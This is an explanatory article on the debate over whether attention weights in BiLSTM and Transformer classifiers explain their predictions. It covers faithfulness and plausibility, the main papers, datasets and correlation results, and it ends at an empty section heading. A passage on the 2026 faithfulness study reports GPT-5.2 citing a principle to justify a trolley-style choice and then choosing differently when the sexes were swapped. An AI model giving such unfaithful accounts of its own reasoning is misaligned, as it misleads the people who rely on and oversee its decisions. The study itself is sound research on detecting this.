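# Do Attention Weights Explain a Model's Predictions? The Diagnostic-Classifier Evidence and the Debate

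## How attention weights work and why people read them as explanations

Attention is a component of neural networks that combines a sequence of vectors, usually one per word of a text, into a single vector by taking a weighted average. The network computes new attention weights for every input, one for each position. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. A larger weight gives a position more influence on the average, so researchers often colour the words of a text by their weights and present the heatmap as the reason for a prediction. Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether these heatmaps explain predictions.

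Attention entered language processing through machine translation. Earlier neural translation systems encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector, and their translations got worse on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) kept one vector per source word and had the network compute a new weighted average of those vectors before producing each word of the translation. They also plotted the weights. For the phrase "European Economic Area", the plot showed the French word "zone" correctly aligned with "Area", skipping "European" and "Economic". They took such plots to show which source positions mattered more for each translated word.

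### The classifier at the centre of the dispute

The 2019 argument was mostly about networks that read one text and assign it to a class, which are simpler than translators. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, drew their main conclusions from a recurrent classifier with a single attention layer. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) kept the same design in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, and called the ordinarily trained version the base model. The base model turns a text of T words into a prediction as follows.

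The model first looks up a vector for each word, called its word embedding. Jain and Wallace used embeddings of 300 numbers on these tasks. At this stage, a word's embedding doesn't depend on context, so "waste" has the same embedding in "a waste of time" and in "waste disposal".

The embeddings then go into a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that processes words in order and updates a running state at each one. Learned gates control how much of the old state survives each update. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) uses two LSTMs, one running left to right and the other right to left. Joining their two states at word t gives one vector, the hidden state h_t. Since one LSTM has already processed everything before word t and the other everything after it, h_t can carry information from the entire text. Bahdanau and colleagues wanted this from their own bidirectional encoder,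 and they expected each vector to emphasise the words around its position.

Next, the attention layer gives every hidden state a score:

s_t = v · tanh(W h_t)

W is a learned matrix and v a learned vector; the tanh function maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. This is additive attention, which Bahdanau and colleagues introduced. In question answering, the formula has a second term inside the tanh that brings in a vector for the question; plain classification omits this term because there is no question.

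The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

α_t = exp(s_t) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_T))

Suppose the text is "what a waste" and the scores for its three words are 1, 0 and 3. Their exponentials are about 2.72, 1 and 20.09, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84. The exponential turns a moderate lead in score into a large lead in weight, but no weight is exactly zero.

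The weights then produce the attention output, the weighted average of the hidden states:

h_α = α_1 h_1 + … + α_T h_T

Finally, an output layer computes the prediction, ŷ = σ(θ · h_α), where θ is a vector of learned parameters. In a two-class task, σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a probability for the positive class. Training adjusts the LSTM, the attention layer and the output layer together, using only the correct class of each text. Nobody marks which words matter, so any pattern in the attention weights comes from training the model to classify correctly.

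It is easy to run attention weights and attention output together, but the output layer receives only h_α and never the weights themselves. In the two-class case, the sum that goes into the sigmoid splits up by position:

θ · h_α = α_1 (θ · h_1) + … + α_T (θ · h_T)

Each position contributes the product of its attention weight and θ · h_t. A position with a weight of 0.8 therefore adds almost nothing if θ · h_t is near zero, while one with a weight of 0.1 can change the prediction if θ · h_t is large. These contributions come from hidden states rather than individual words, because h_t already mixes word t with its surroundings.

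### Self-attention in Transformers

Most current language models use a different architecture, the Transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for translation. The Transformer has no recurrent network and moves information between positions only through attention. This mechanism is called self-attention because each position can draw on the other positions of the same text.

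A self-attention layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key. A softmax over all j turns those scores into attention weights, and the output at position i is the weighted average of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

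Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing with d_k, the number of entries in each query and key vector. If those entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance d_k. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients nearly vanish, which would slow learning.

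Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The layer joins the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by another matrix. The original Transformer had six encoder layers and six decoder layers, with eight heads in each attention block. In the decoder, a mask blocks attention to later positions, so a prediction can depend only on what precedes it.

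The 2017 encoder produces far more attention weights than the BiLSTM classifier, which produces one attention distribution per text. The encoder produces 48 distributions for every position (six layers of eight heads), or 960 for a sentence of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Anyone drawing a heatmap has to choose among them or combine them. The weights are also further from the prediction. They apply to value vectors, which the layer then mixes across heads and passes through a feed-forward network. Each block also adds its input to its output, so some information moves up through the layers at its own position without being weighted by attention. From the second layer on, the vectors that attention averages are already mixtures of many positions, much as hidden states are in a BiLSTM.

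### Why a heatmap looks like an explanation

A heatmap of the classifier's attention weights is appealing because it gives one number per word, and the numbers can be read as shares of a whole. The model computes the weights while making its prediction, so getting them requires no separate method. The highest weights also often fall on the words a reader would pick. Jain and Wallace show a negative film review in which the word "waste" stands out in the heatmap, and they grant that it is tempting to hold that word largely responsible for the classifier's prediction.

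Many researchers before 2019 read attention weights as explanations, or at least wrote as if they did. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, put one attention layer over words and another over sentences, and visualised both. *"Attention" for Detecting Unreliable News in the Information Age* (2017) applied a modified version of their network to news articles. It said such visualisations gave insight into how the network decides, and contrasted the network with black-box methods. As late as February 2019, *Interpretable Structure-aware Document Encoders with Hierarchical Attention* (2019) described a network that gave heavy weight to the "Career" section of a Wikipedia article and correctly classified the article as being about an artist. The paper concluded from a visualisation which parts of the document had influenced the prediction.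 Vaswani and colleagues were more tentative and listed more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of self-attention.

Jain and Wallace summed up the prevailing view with a quotation from *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016): "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". In the rest of that sentence, Li and colleagues limited the claim, "at least", to tasks where the model aligns inputs with outputs, such as translation and summarization. A translated word usually corresponds to one or two source words, so a bilingual reader can check whether a weight is right, but a verdict of "negative" on a whole film review has no such counterpart in the text. The 2019 dispute is largely about classification tasks like this one, which the qualification leaves out.

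For a practical medical task, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, built a network that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. It computes a separate attention distribution for each code, and the most heavily weighted snippet of text serves as the explanation for that code. A physician rated snippets from this network and three other methods without knowing which method had produced each one. For an aneurysm code, the attention snippet mentioned a "hepatic artery branch pseudoaneurysm", and the physician marked it informative. For systolic heart failure, the attention snippet described heart valves, and the physician did not mark it informative, while a plain logistic regression found a passage on "systolic dysfunction" that the physician rated highly informative. Mullenbach and colleagues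 concluded that attention identifies meaningful explanations. However, their evaluation measured whether a snippet made sense to a doctor as grounds for the code, so a snippet could be rated informative even if the network had relied on something else.

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) had already recognized this difficulty in *RETAIN*, a system that predicted heart failure from patients' past visits and was meant to let clinicians follow the prediction. They wrote that recurrence in the hidden states of the standard design hinders interpretation, so they used recurrent networks to produce the attention weights and applied those weights to simple linear embeddings of each visit. They still calculated the contribution of each diagnosis or medication by multiplying its visit's weight by the other factors on the path to the output, as in the split by position above, rather than reading importance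 from the visit weights alone.

Researchers on both sides of the 2019 debate had also taken part in this practice. Wiegreffe co-wrote the medical coding paper, and Jain and Wallace note that one of them had presented a form of attention as a source of interpretability.

### Diagnostic classifiers and MLPs

Besides inspecting attention weights directly, researchers can train a second model on them. A diagnostic classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train on another model's internal quantities to test what information they contain. For example, they freeze the original model, extract its hidden states, and train the probe to predict a property from them, such as whether each word is a noun or a verb. If the probe does better than it could without the hidden states, they contain information about that property. This comparison is essential because a probe can score well on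 an easy task whatever input it receives.

The probe is often a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. It multiplies its input by a matrix of learned numbers, adds learned constants, applies a simple nonlinear function such as tanh to each result, and repeats this for each layer. An MLP doesn't retain earlier inputs, so if it processes a text one word at a time, its result for "good" is the same after "very" as after "not". Wiegreffe and Pinter's diagnostic, the guided MLP, makes use of this insensitivity to context. It takes a weighted average of the results for single words, using attention weights that the experimenters fixed in advance.

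### The datasets

Jain and Wallace studied classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Wiegreffe and Pinter limited their study to six English datasets with two classes each. Most of the evidence on BiLSTM classifiers in the debate comes from those six datasets.

Two of the datasets test sentiment classification. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) consists of single sentences with sentiment ratings from 1 to 5; Jain and Wallace dropped the neutral ones and split the rest into negative and positive. IMDb contains full-length film reviews. Two others test topic classification. In AG News, the model separates world news from business news, and in 20 Newsgroups, it separates baseball posts from hockey posts. The last two come from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive-care records. In Diabetes, the model predicts whether a discharge summary carries the billing code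 for diabetes. In Anemia, every patient has anemia, and the model predicts whether it is acute or chronic.

| Dataset | Negative / positive class | Average length (tokens) | Training texts (neg. / pos.) | Test texts (neg. / pos.) | Positive share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | negative / positive | 19 | 3,034 / 3,321 | 863 / 862 | 50% |
| IMDb | negative / positive | 179 | 12,500 / 12,500 | 2,184 / 2,172 | 50% |
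| Diabetes | no diabetes code / diabetes code | 1,858 | 6,381 / 1,353 | 1,295 / 319 | 20% |
| Anemia | acute / chronic | 2,188 | 1,847 / 3,251 | 460 / 802 | 64% |
| AG News | world / business | 36 | 30,000 / 30,000 | 1,900 / 1,900 | 50% |
| 20 Newsgroups | baseball / hockey | 115 | 716 / 710 | 151 / 183 | 55% |

The texts vary widely in length. A uniform distribution gives each token a weight of about 0.05 in an average SST sentence and less than 0.0005 in an average Anemia summary. The medical datasets are also unbalanced in opposite directions, which affects how to interpret their scores.

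### Three measures

Wiegreffe and Pinter score classifiers by F1 on the positive class. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are correct, with recall, the share of truly positive texts that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. On Diabetes, a model that always answered "negative" would be right on 80% of the test set, but its F1 would be 0 because it would find no diabetic patients. A model that always answered "positive" would score about 0.33 on Diabetes, 0.67 on SST and IMDb, and 0.78 on Anemia. These scores are a useful baseline, so an F1 of 0.8 is a good result on Diabetes but a poor one on Anemia, where it is barely above the baseline.

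Total variation distance (TVD) measures how far apart two predictions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that they give to each class:

TVD(ŷ_1, ŷ_2) = ½ Σ_i |ŷ_1i − ŷ_2i|

With two classes, the total variation distance (TVD) is the absolute difference between the probabilities that two models give the positive class. If one model gives a review a 0.90 chance of being positive and another gives it 0.70, the TVD is 0.20. Identical predictions have a TVD of 0, and the maximum is 1.

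For the distance between two attention distributions, both papers use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It compares each distribution with ᾱ, the average of the two:

JSD(α_1, α_2) = ½ KL(α_1 ‖ ᾱ) + ½ KL(α_2 ‖ ᾱ)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_t p_t ln(p_t / q_t), a standard measure of how poorly q approximates p. JSD is 0 when the distributions are identical. It reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when no position has weight in both distributions, because each nonzero weight is then twice the average at its position and both KL divergences equal ln 2. JSD does not grow in proportion to the amount of weight moved. In a two-word text, moving 0.2 of the weight by changing 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6 gives a JSD of 0.02, while moving 0.8 by changing 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.37.

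Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that the attention weights of such classifiers do not explain their predictions, because the weights agree poorly with other measures of a word's importance and very different weights can leave a prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that the answer depends on what "explanation" means, and they proposed their own tests, including the guided MLP.

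## What it would mean for attention to explain a prediction

Researchers used "interpretable" and "explanation" in conflicting senses well before the attention debate. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that few papers defined interpretability and that their reasons for wanting it varied. He separated transparency, an understanding of how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a prediction but may leave the mechanism obscure. People explain their own decisions post hoc, since nobody can describe the algorithm their brain ran.

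Lipton described transparency at three levels. A model is simulatable if a person could take its input and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a node in a decision tree stands for patients with blood pressure above a certain value. Algorithmic transparency concerns training, for example whether anyone can prove that it will reach a unique solution. Lipton did not think any type of model was transparent by nature, since a linear model with enough features can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

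### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked researchers to distinguish between two other standards, faithfulness and plausibility. A faithful explanation accurately represents how the model reached its prediction, while a plausible one convinces people, whether or not the model worked that way.

To show how far the two can diverge, they invented a system that adds a heatmap to every answer. The heatmap highlights random content words if the answer is correct and random punctuation marks if it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words plausible, so they trust those answers and doubt the others, and they make better decisions with the heatmap than without it. But the heatmap is unfaithful, because it has no connection with what the model used. It also fails Lipton's standard of transparency, because it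 reveals no part of the mechanism.

An accurate heatmap can fail in the opposite way, by being too complex to understand. Suppose a heatmap covers a discharge summary of 2,188 tokens, the average length in the Anemia dataset, and colours each token by α_t (θ · h_t), the exact amount that its position adds to the sum behind the BiLSTM's prediction. Suppose it also lists the value of every LSTM gate at every step, to show how each hidden state came about. This record would be accurate, but no doctor could work through it in a reasonable time, and the hidden states have no plain-language meaning, so it would make the model neither simulatable nor decomposable. It also wouldn't convince anyone who couldn't read it. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) point out that if explanations did not have to be accessible to users, the most faithful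 one would be the black-box model itself.

An ordinary attention heatmap is much easier to read than that record, and unlike the invented heatmap, it shows numbers that the model computed and used. Wiegreffe and Pinter called this partial transparency, in Lipton's sense of decomposability, because the attention layer produces an easily understood weighting of hidden states. Researchers dispute whether that weighting also explains the prediction.

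### The 2019 argument, premise by premise

Jain and Wallace asked whether attention weights indicate why a model made its prediction, which they identified with faithful explanation. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions, they agree with other measures of each word's importance.
2. If attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, very different weights would have produced a different prediction.
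3. In BiLSTM models, attention weights agree only weakly and inconsistently with other importance measures.
4. In the same models, very different weights often leave the prediction almost unchanged.
5. Therefore, the attention weights of these models do not faithfully explain their predictions.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3 alone, and also from premises 2 and 4 alone, so anyone who defends attention as an explanation has to reject at least one premise from each pair. Experiments can support premises 3 and 4, but premises 1 and 2 are claims about what a faithful explanation requires, so they need an argument about definitions.

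Premise 1 relies on measures such as the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change to a word's input, and leave-one-out, which gives the effect of deleting the word. If attention disagrees with these measures, either could be wrong. Jain and Wallace did not treat the measures as ground truth, and they admitted that the required strength of agreement is subjective. They still thought that consistently poor agreement with several measures should worry anyone who relies on heatmaps. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the paper convincing and did not challenge it. Bibal and colleagues report that Neely and colleagues (2021) later found only slight agreement among explanation methods in general and concluded that agreement should not be a criterion.

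Premise 2 requires an explanation to be what Wiegreffe and Pinter call exclusive. Jain and Wallace illustrated this with the negative film review in which the attention heatmap highlights "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the model's output at 0.01. A reader who saw only the heatmap for those weights would conclude that "was" was responsible for the prediction, and Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be responsible.

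A two-word example shows how strict premise 2 is. Suppose θ · h_t is −4.6 at both positions. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a sum of −4.6, which the sigmoid function converts into a probability of 0.01. Swapping the weights gives the same result. The original weights correctly describe how the model computed the sum, since 90% of it came from the first position. But the prediction did not depend on the weights, so under premise 2 they do not explain it.

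Jain and Wallace acknowledged that attention could still be defended as an explanation if one prediction can have several acceptable explanations. Attention might then pick out words that are sufficient for the prediction without listing all such words. They argued that the model should in that case highlight every plausible explanation, but conceded that others might accept a sufficient one.

### "An" explanation or "the" explanation

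Wiegreffe and Pinter held that attention scores provide "an explanation; not the explanation". A binary classifier reduces a whole text to one number, and an average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so we should expect many ways of combining them to produce the same number. The trained attention layer produces one of these combinations, and in their view the existence of others does not make it false or meaningless.

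How far this reply succeeds depends on what kind of explanation is meant. Wiegreffe and Pinter cite definitions by Rudin and by Riedl that require an explanation only to be a plausible account of a decision, like the story a person tells to justify a past action, which may not match what happened in their brain. Two different stories can both be plausible, so premise 2 fails for explanations of this kind. Finding out whether a heatmap is plausible requires asking people, which Jain and Wallace did not do.

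Jain and Wallace, however, asked how responsible each word was for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter matched this to Lipton's simulatability, an understanding of the model as a whole. They conceded that exclusivity is well defined under that meaning, since attention does not reveal how a model's inputs lead to its outputs if the model can produce diverse attention weights for the same prediction. They objected to how Jain and Wallace had tested whether a model can do this, mainly because the alternative weights did not come from a trained model, and designed a stricter test. They wrote that their own results should give pause to anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention.

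The drawback of defending attention as merely plausible is that a plausible explanation need not come from the model at all. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and can produce persuasive reasons for a classifier's decisions, with no guarantee that the classifier used them. Someone debugging a classifier, or checking whether it relies on a patient's sex, needs more than plausibility. The reply is more useful to them if "an explanation" means a faithful but partial one, such as a correct account of how the model weighted its hidden states. Attention weights give such an account in the two-word example, but they would mislead a user who wanted to know which word to change to get a different prediction.

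### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Defending attention as a plausible explanation is also risky when people mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation the judge assumes is the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

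Jacovi and Goldberg excluded human judgement from tests of faithfulness because people cannot tell whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning. If they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also excluded comparisons with human-provided correct answers, because a faithful method has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. Claims that a model is interpretable by design have to be tested in the same way, and attention was one of their examples.

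Jacovi and Goldberg also traced the two 2019 papers to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace relied on the *prediction assumption* that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the *model assumption* that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions.

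The model assumption is open to doubt. Two programs can sort every list correctly by different procedures, so faithful accounts of them would differ. Likewise, if two trained classifiers agree on every review but have different attention weights, they may work differently, and their different heatmaps may both be accurate.

Heatmaps require a further *linearity assumption*, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg did not endorse this assumption. A classifier that treats "not good" as negative violates independence, because the effect of "good" depends on "not".

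Jacovi and Goldberg's larger objection was to using counterexamples to label methods unfaithful. Any readable explanation simplifies the model and loses information, so the explanation and the model will always disagree on some inputs. Anyone who searches for such inputs will eventually find them for every method. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to measure instead whether a method is faithful enough to be useful, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input space. Attention could then be faithful enough on some inputs and not on others. Jain and Wallace's results suggest this, since changing the weights did alter predictions for patients whom the model classed as diabetic. But Jacovi and Goldberg left the measure, and any threshold for "enough", to future work.

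### Two definitions from 2026

Two papers from 2026 give definitions that researchers can turn into measurements. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness by the effects of interventions, such as masking a word. An explanation has to predict how much the model's output score will change, and the error may not exceed a tolerance ξ:

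|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

If a heatmap implies that masking "waste" will raise the score for "positive" by 2.0 and the score actually rises by 1.8, the error is 0.2, and the explanation passes at a tolerance of 0.3. Attention weights alone cannot be tested this way because they are never negative, so they don't indicate whether masking a word would raise or lower the score. Testing them requires an added rule that converts weights into predicted changes, and a failure might then come from the rule rather than the weights.

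Their definition also requires validity, meaning that training must have prepared the model for the intervention. If a model was never trained on masked words, its output after masking may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the importance of the word. The same concern applies to Jain and Wallace's alternative weights, which they imposed on an output layer that had been trained with the original weights.

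Madsen and colleagues also distinguish causal faithfulness from semantic faithfulness. In their example, an internal variable is labelled "sports" but also encodes gender. An explanation could perfectly predict the effect of changing the variable and still mislead people about what the variable represents. Attention heatmaps for BiLSTMs have this problem because they colour single words, while the weights apply to hidden states that also contain information from the surrounding words. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mismatch caused the weak agreement they found.

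Madsen and colleagues argue that methods applied to ordinarily trained models do not guarantee these conditions. They have an interest in a strict standard because they work at Guide Labs, a company that builds models to meet the conditions. But a researcher can compare the predicted and observed changes in any model where the intervention is valid.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from what an explanation lets other people do. A faithful explanation, in their view, should help an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. They tested the explanations that language models write for their own answers, not attention weights. An observer, itself a language model, saw a question and the tested model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to a similar question, once with the explanation and once without it. Their measure,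 Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the NSG is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income, explanations had an NSG of 11% to 37%. Some explanations were badly misleading. For example, GPT-5.2 justified letting a car run over four men, rather than swerve into four women, by citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

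This test avoids the flaw that Jacovi and Goldberg exposed with their invented heatmap. The heatmap's users judged whether an answer was correct, whereas Mayne and colleagues' observers predict what the model will do, right or wrong. Even so, a high NSG does not prove that an explanation describes the model's internal process. When Mayne and colleagues substituted explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer, the average NSG for each model family fell only slightly, from 30–36% to 28–33%. They interpret the consistent difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. However, the substitute explanations still produced most of the gain, although the models that wrote them had no access to the original model's workings.

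### How other research communities framed the question

Researchers from several areas joined the debate after 2019, often without citing one another. Bibal and colleagues surveyed this work and found that many researchers had changed the question, some by asking it separately for each task. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) argued that when the input is a single text, attention acts as a gate on the hidden states and its weights do not explain the model's reasoning. Changing the weights did much more damage in tasks with two texts, such as translation, and they considered attention a better candidate for explanation there.

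Vashishth and colleagues also asked human raters whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to a prediction, and the raters agreed closely with one another. Another group trained attention to match the words that people highlight. Bibal and colleagues consider this promising because it often improves accuracy as well as plausibility. However, a plausible heatmap is weaker evidence of anything else when the model was trained to produce it.

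Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) argued on philosophical grounds that attention weights alone cannot causally explain a model's behaviour. A causal explanation requires isolating the link between attention and the output from the rest of the model, which they considered impossible. They proposed non-causal explanations instead, such as mathematical ones. Their argument also counts against using premise 2 as a causal test, because replacing the weights while holding everything else fixed assumes that the link can be isolated.

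Bibal and colleagues also distinguish global explanations, which describe a model's general behaviour, from local explanations of single decisions. Evidence that one part of a Transformer tends to connect verbs with their objects supports a global explanation, but it does not establish why the model classified a particular review as negative.

### Which test bears on which meaning

| What "explain" could mean | What attention would have to do | Test that bears on it |
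|---|---|---|
| Plausible explanation | Highlight words that people find convincing | Human ratings of heatmaps |
| Faithful explanation, by premise 1 | Agree with other measures of importance | Correlation with gradients and leave-one-out |
| Faithful explanation, by premise 2 | Change substantially only if the prediction changes | Shuffled weights, adversarial weights and trained adversaries |
| Faithful explanation, by intervention | Predict what happens when someone alters the input or the model | Ablation of words or model parts |
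| Faithful explanation, by prediction of behaviour | Help an observer predict the model's outputs | A second model that learns to predict the first from its attention |
| Partial transparency | Correspond to something people understand | Probes trained on attention, which show what information is present but not whether the model uses it |

The guided MLP doesn't fit neatly into any row. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that if attention weights from a trained LSTM help the MLP, the weights fulfil "a certain sense of explainability". The test measures whether the weights mark words that help a classifier with no access to context do the task. Its F1 scores depend on the correct class of each text, and Jacovi and Goldberg rule out judging faithfulness on that basis. A good score is therefore direct evidence about the weights and the task, but a conclusion about what the LSTM relied on needs a further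 argument.

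## Do attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance?

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and leave-one-out. Agreement was weak in BiLSTMs and much stronger in a model that ignores context. The weak agreement is evidence against attention as an explanation only if a faithful explanation would have to agree with these measures, so the measures and the method of comparison need checking too.

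### Gradients and leave-one-out

The gradient measures how fast the prediction changes when a word's input changes slightly. The classifier's input has a 1 in the vocabulary slot of the word at position t, and that 1 selects the word's embedding, e_t. Jain and Wallace took the derivative of the prediction with respect to the 1 and dropped the sign. By the chain rule, this equals

g_t = |e_t · ∂ŷ/∂e_t|

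In effect, g_t is the rate at which the prediction changes as the embedding is scaled. If scaling the embedding of "waste" up by 1% lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.002, g_t is 0.2.

A word can affect the prediction by changing the hidden states and by changing the attention weights that the model computes from them. Jain and Wallace excluded the second effect by cutting the gradient at the attention layer, which treats the weights as constants. Their gradient therefore gives the effect of a small change to a word when all the weights stay as shown in the heatmap.

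Leave-one-out doesn't need this choice. The experimenter deletes the word and runs the whole model again, which lets the attention weights change. The word's importance is the total variation distance between the two predictions. If deleting "great" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.60, the importance of "great" is 0.30.

To compare either measure with attention, Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of words in a text and checks whether both measures rank the same word higher:

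τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. In the earlier example, the words of "what a waste" had attention weights of 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84. Suppose their gradients are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.60. Both measures rank "waste" first, but they put "what" and "a" in opposite orders. They therefore agree on two of the three pairs of words and disagree on one, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

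### Weak agreement in BiLSTMs

Jain and Wallace calculated τ for each test text and averaged the results by predicted class, both for the BiLSTM and for a simpler model with an averaging encoder. The simpler model also has an attention layer, but it computes each h_t from the embedding of word t alone, using a learned projection that sets negative results to zero. It performed about as well as the BiLSTM on classification but much worse on question answering.

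| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM (neg. / pos.) | Gradient, averaging encoder (neg. / pos.) | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM (neg. / pos.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| IMDb | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| Diabetes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| Anemia | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.44 |
| AG News | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
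| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |

In the BiLSTM, attention and gradients agreed moderately on most datasets and hardly at all on 20 Newsgroups. Leave-one-out gave similar results, so cutting the gradient does not explain the weak agreement. On IMDb and the two medical datasets, the correlation was statistically significant for nearly every text, but Jain and Wallace attributed this to the texts' length, since a long text contains enough pairs of words to make even a weak correlation significant.

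Their hypothesis for the gap between the two encoders was that a BiLSTM's hidden states mix words, while the heatmap colours single words. The mathematics of the gradient supports this. With the weights held fixed, the effect of word t on the sum behind the prediction is

∂(θ · h_α)/∂e_t = Σ_s α_s ∂(θ · h_s)/∂e_t

The sum runs over every position s because word t may affect any of the hidden states. In "not good", the LSTM can carry information about "not" into the hidden state at "good". If most of the attention falls on "good", then "not" has a small weight but can still have a large gradient.

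In the averaging encoder, word t affects only its own hidden state, so the sum reduces to α_t ∂(θ · h_t)/∂e_t. The attention weight is a factor in this gradient, so some agreement between the two is almost automatic. The values of 0.65 to 0.81 therefore indicate how large τ can be when each weight applies to only one word, but they don't prove that this model's attention picks out the right words.

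### Ground truth and noise

Neither measure gives the true importance of a word. Suppose a film review contains both "terrible" and "awful", and either word is enough for a negative prediction. Deleting one changes little because the other remains, so leave-one-out gives both words a low score. Attention might weight both heavily, and the disagreement would not be evidence against attention.

Jain and Wallace did not claim to have ground truth, but they found that gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either. On average, τ between the two was more than 0.2 higher than between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than between attention and gradients. The one exception was SNLI, the natural language inference dataset. The agreement between gradients and leave-one-out makes it harder to dismiss both measures as arbitrary. However,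 both change one word at a time, so they may agree on a text like the review above because they have the same weakness.

The other objection is that Kendall's τ counts all pairs of words equally, including pairs in which neither word matters. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, or 15,931 pairs. If only ten words matter, 14,196 of those pairs (89%) consist of two unimportant words. If attention and gradients agree on every pair that includes an important word and order the others at random, the expected τ is only 0.11. Yet both measures rank the same ten words at the top in the same order, and those are the words a reader would notice in a heatmap.

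Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words could lower τ, but argued that such noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and between attention and leave-one-out in the averaging encoder, where τ was on average about 0.375 higher than in the BiLSTM. This rules out the idea that unimportant words always come in random order, but attention in BiLSTMs could still agree strongly with the other measures on the most important words, because the measures in those comparisons may also agree about unimportant words. In the averaging encoder, for example, the attention weight scales the effect of every word, important or not. Jain and Wallace conceded that attention might agree with the other measures on only the top few words.

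In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) considered τ misleading for this reason and used Pearson correlation instead. Pearson correlation uses the sizes of the values as well as their order, so a few large weights affect it more than many tiny ones. For an ordinary LSTM, they found average correlations between attention and gradients of 0.71 on SST, 0.80 on IMDb and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups. These are much higher than the τ values, although the comparison is rough because their encoder ran in only one direction. Agreement was weaker on some other datasets, at 0.43 for Amazon reviews and 0.19 for judging whether two questions are paraphrases. Pearson correlation can also overstate agreement, since one word with a large value on both measures can produce a high correlation even if the measures disagree about the other words. Even so, the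 very low τ on 20 Newsgroups is poor evidence that attention weights are highest on the wrong words there.

### Erasing attention weights

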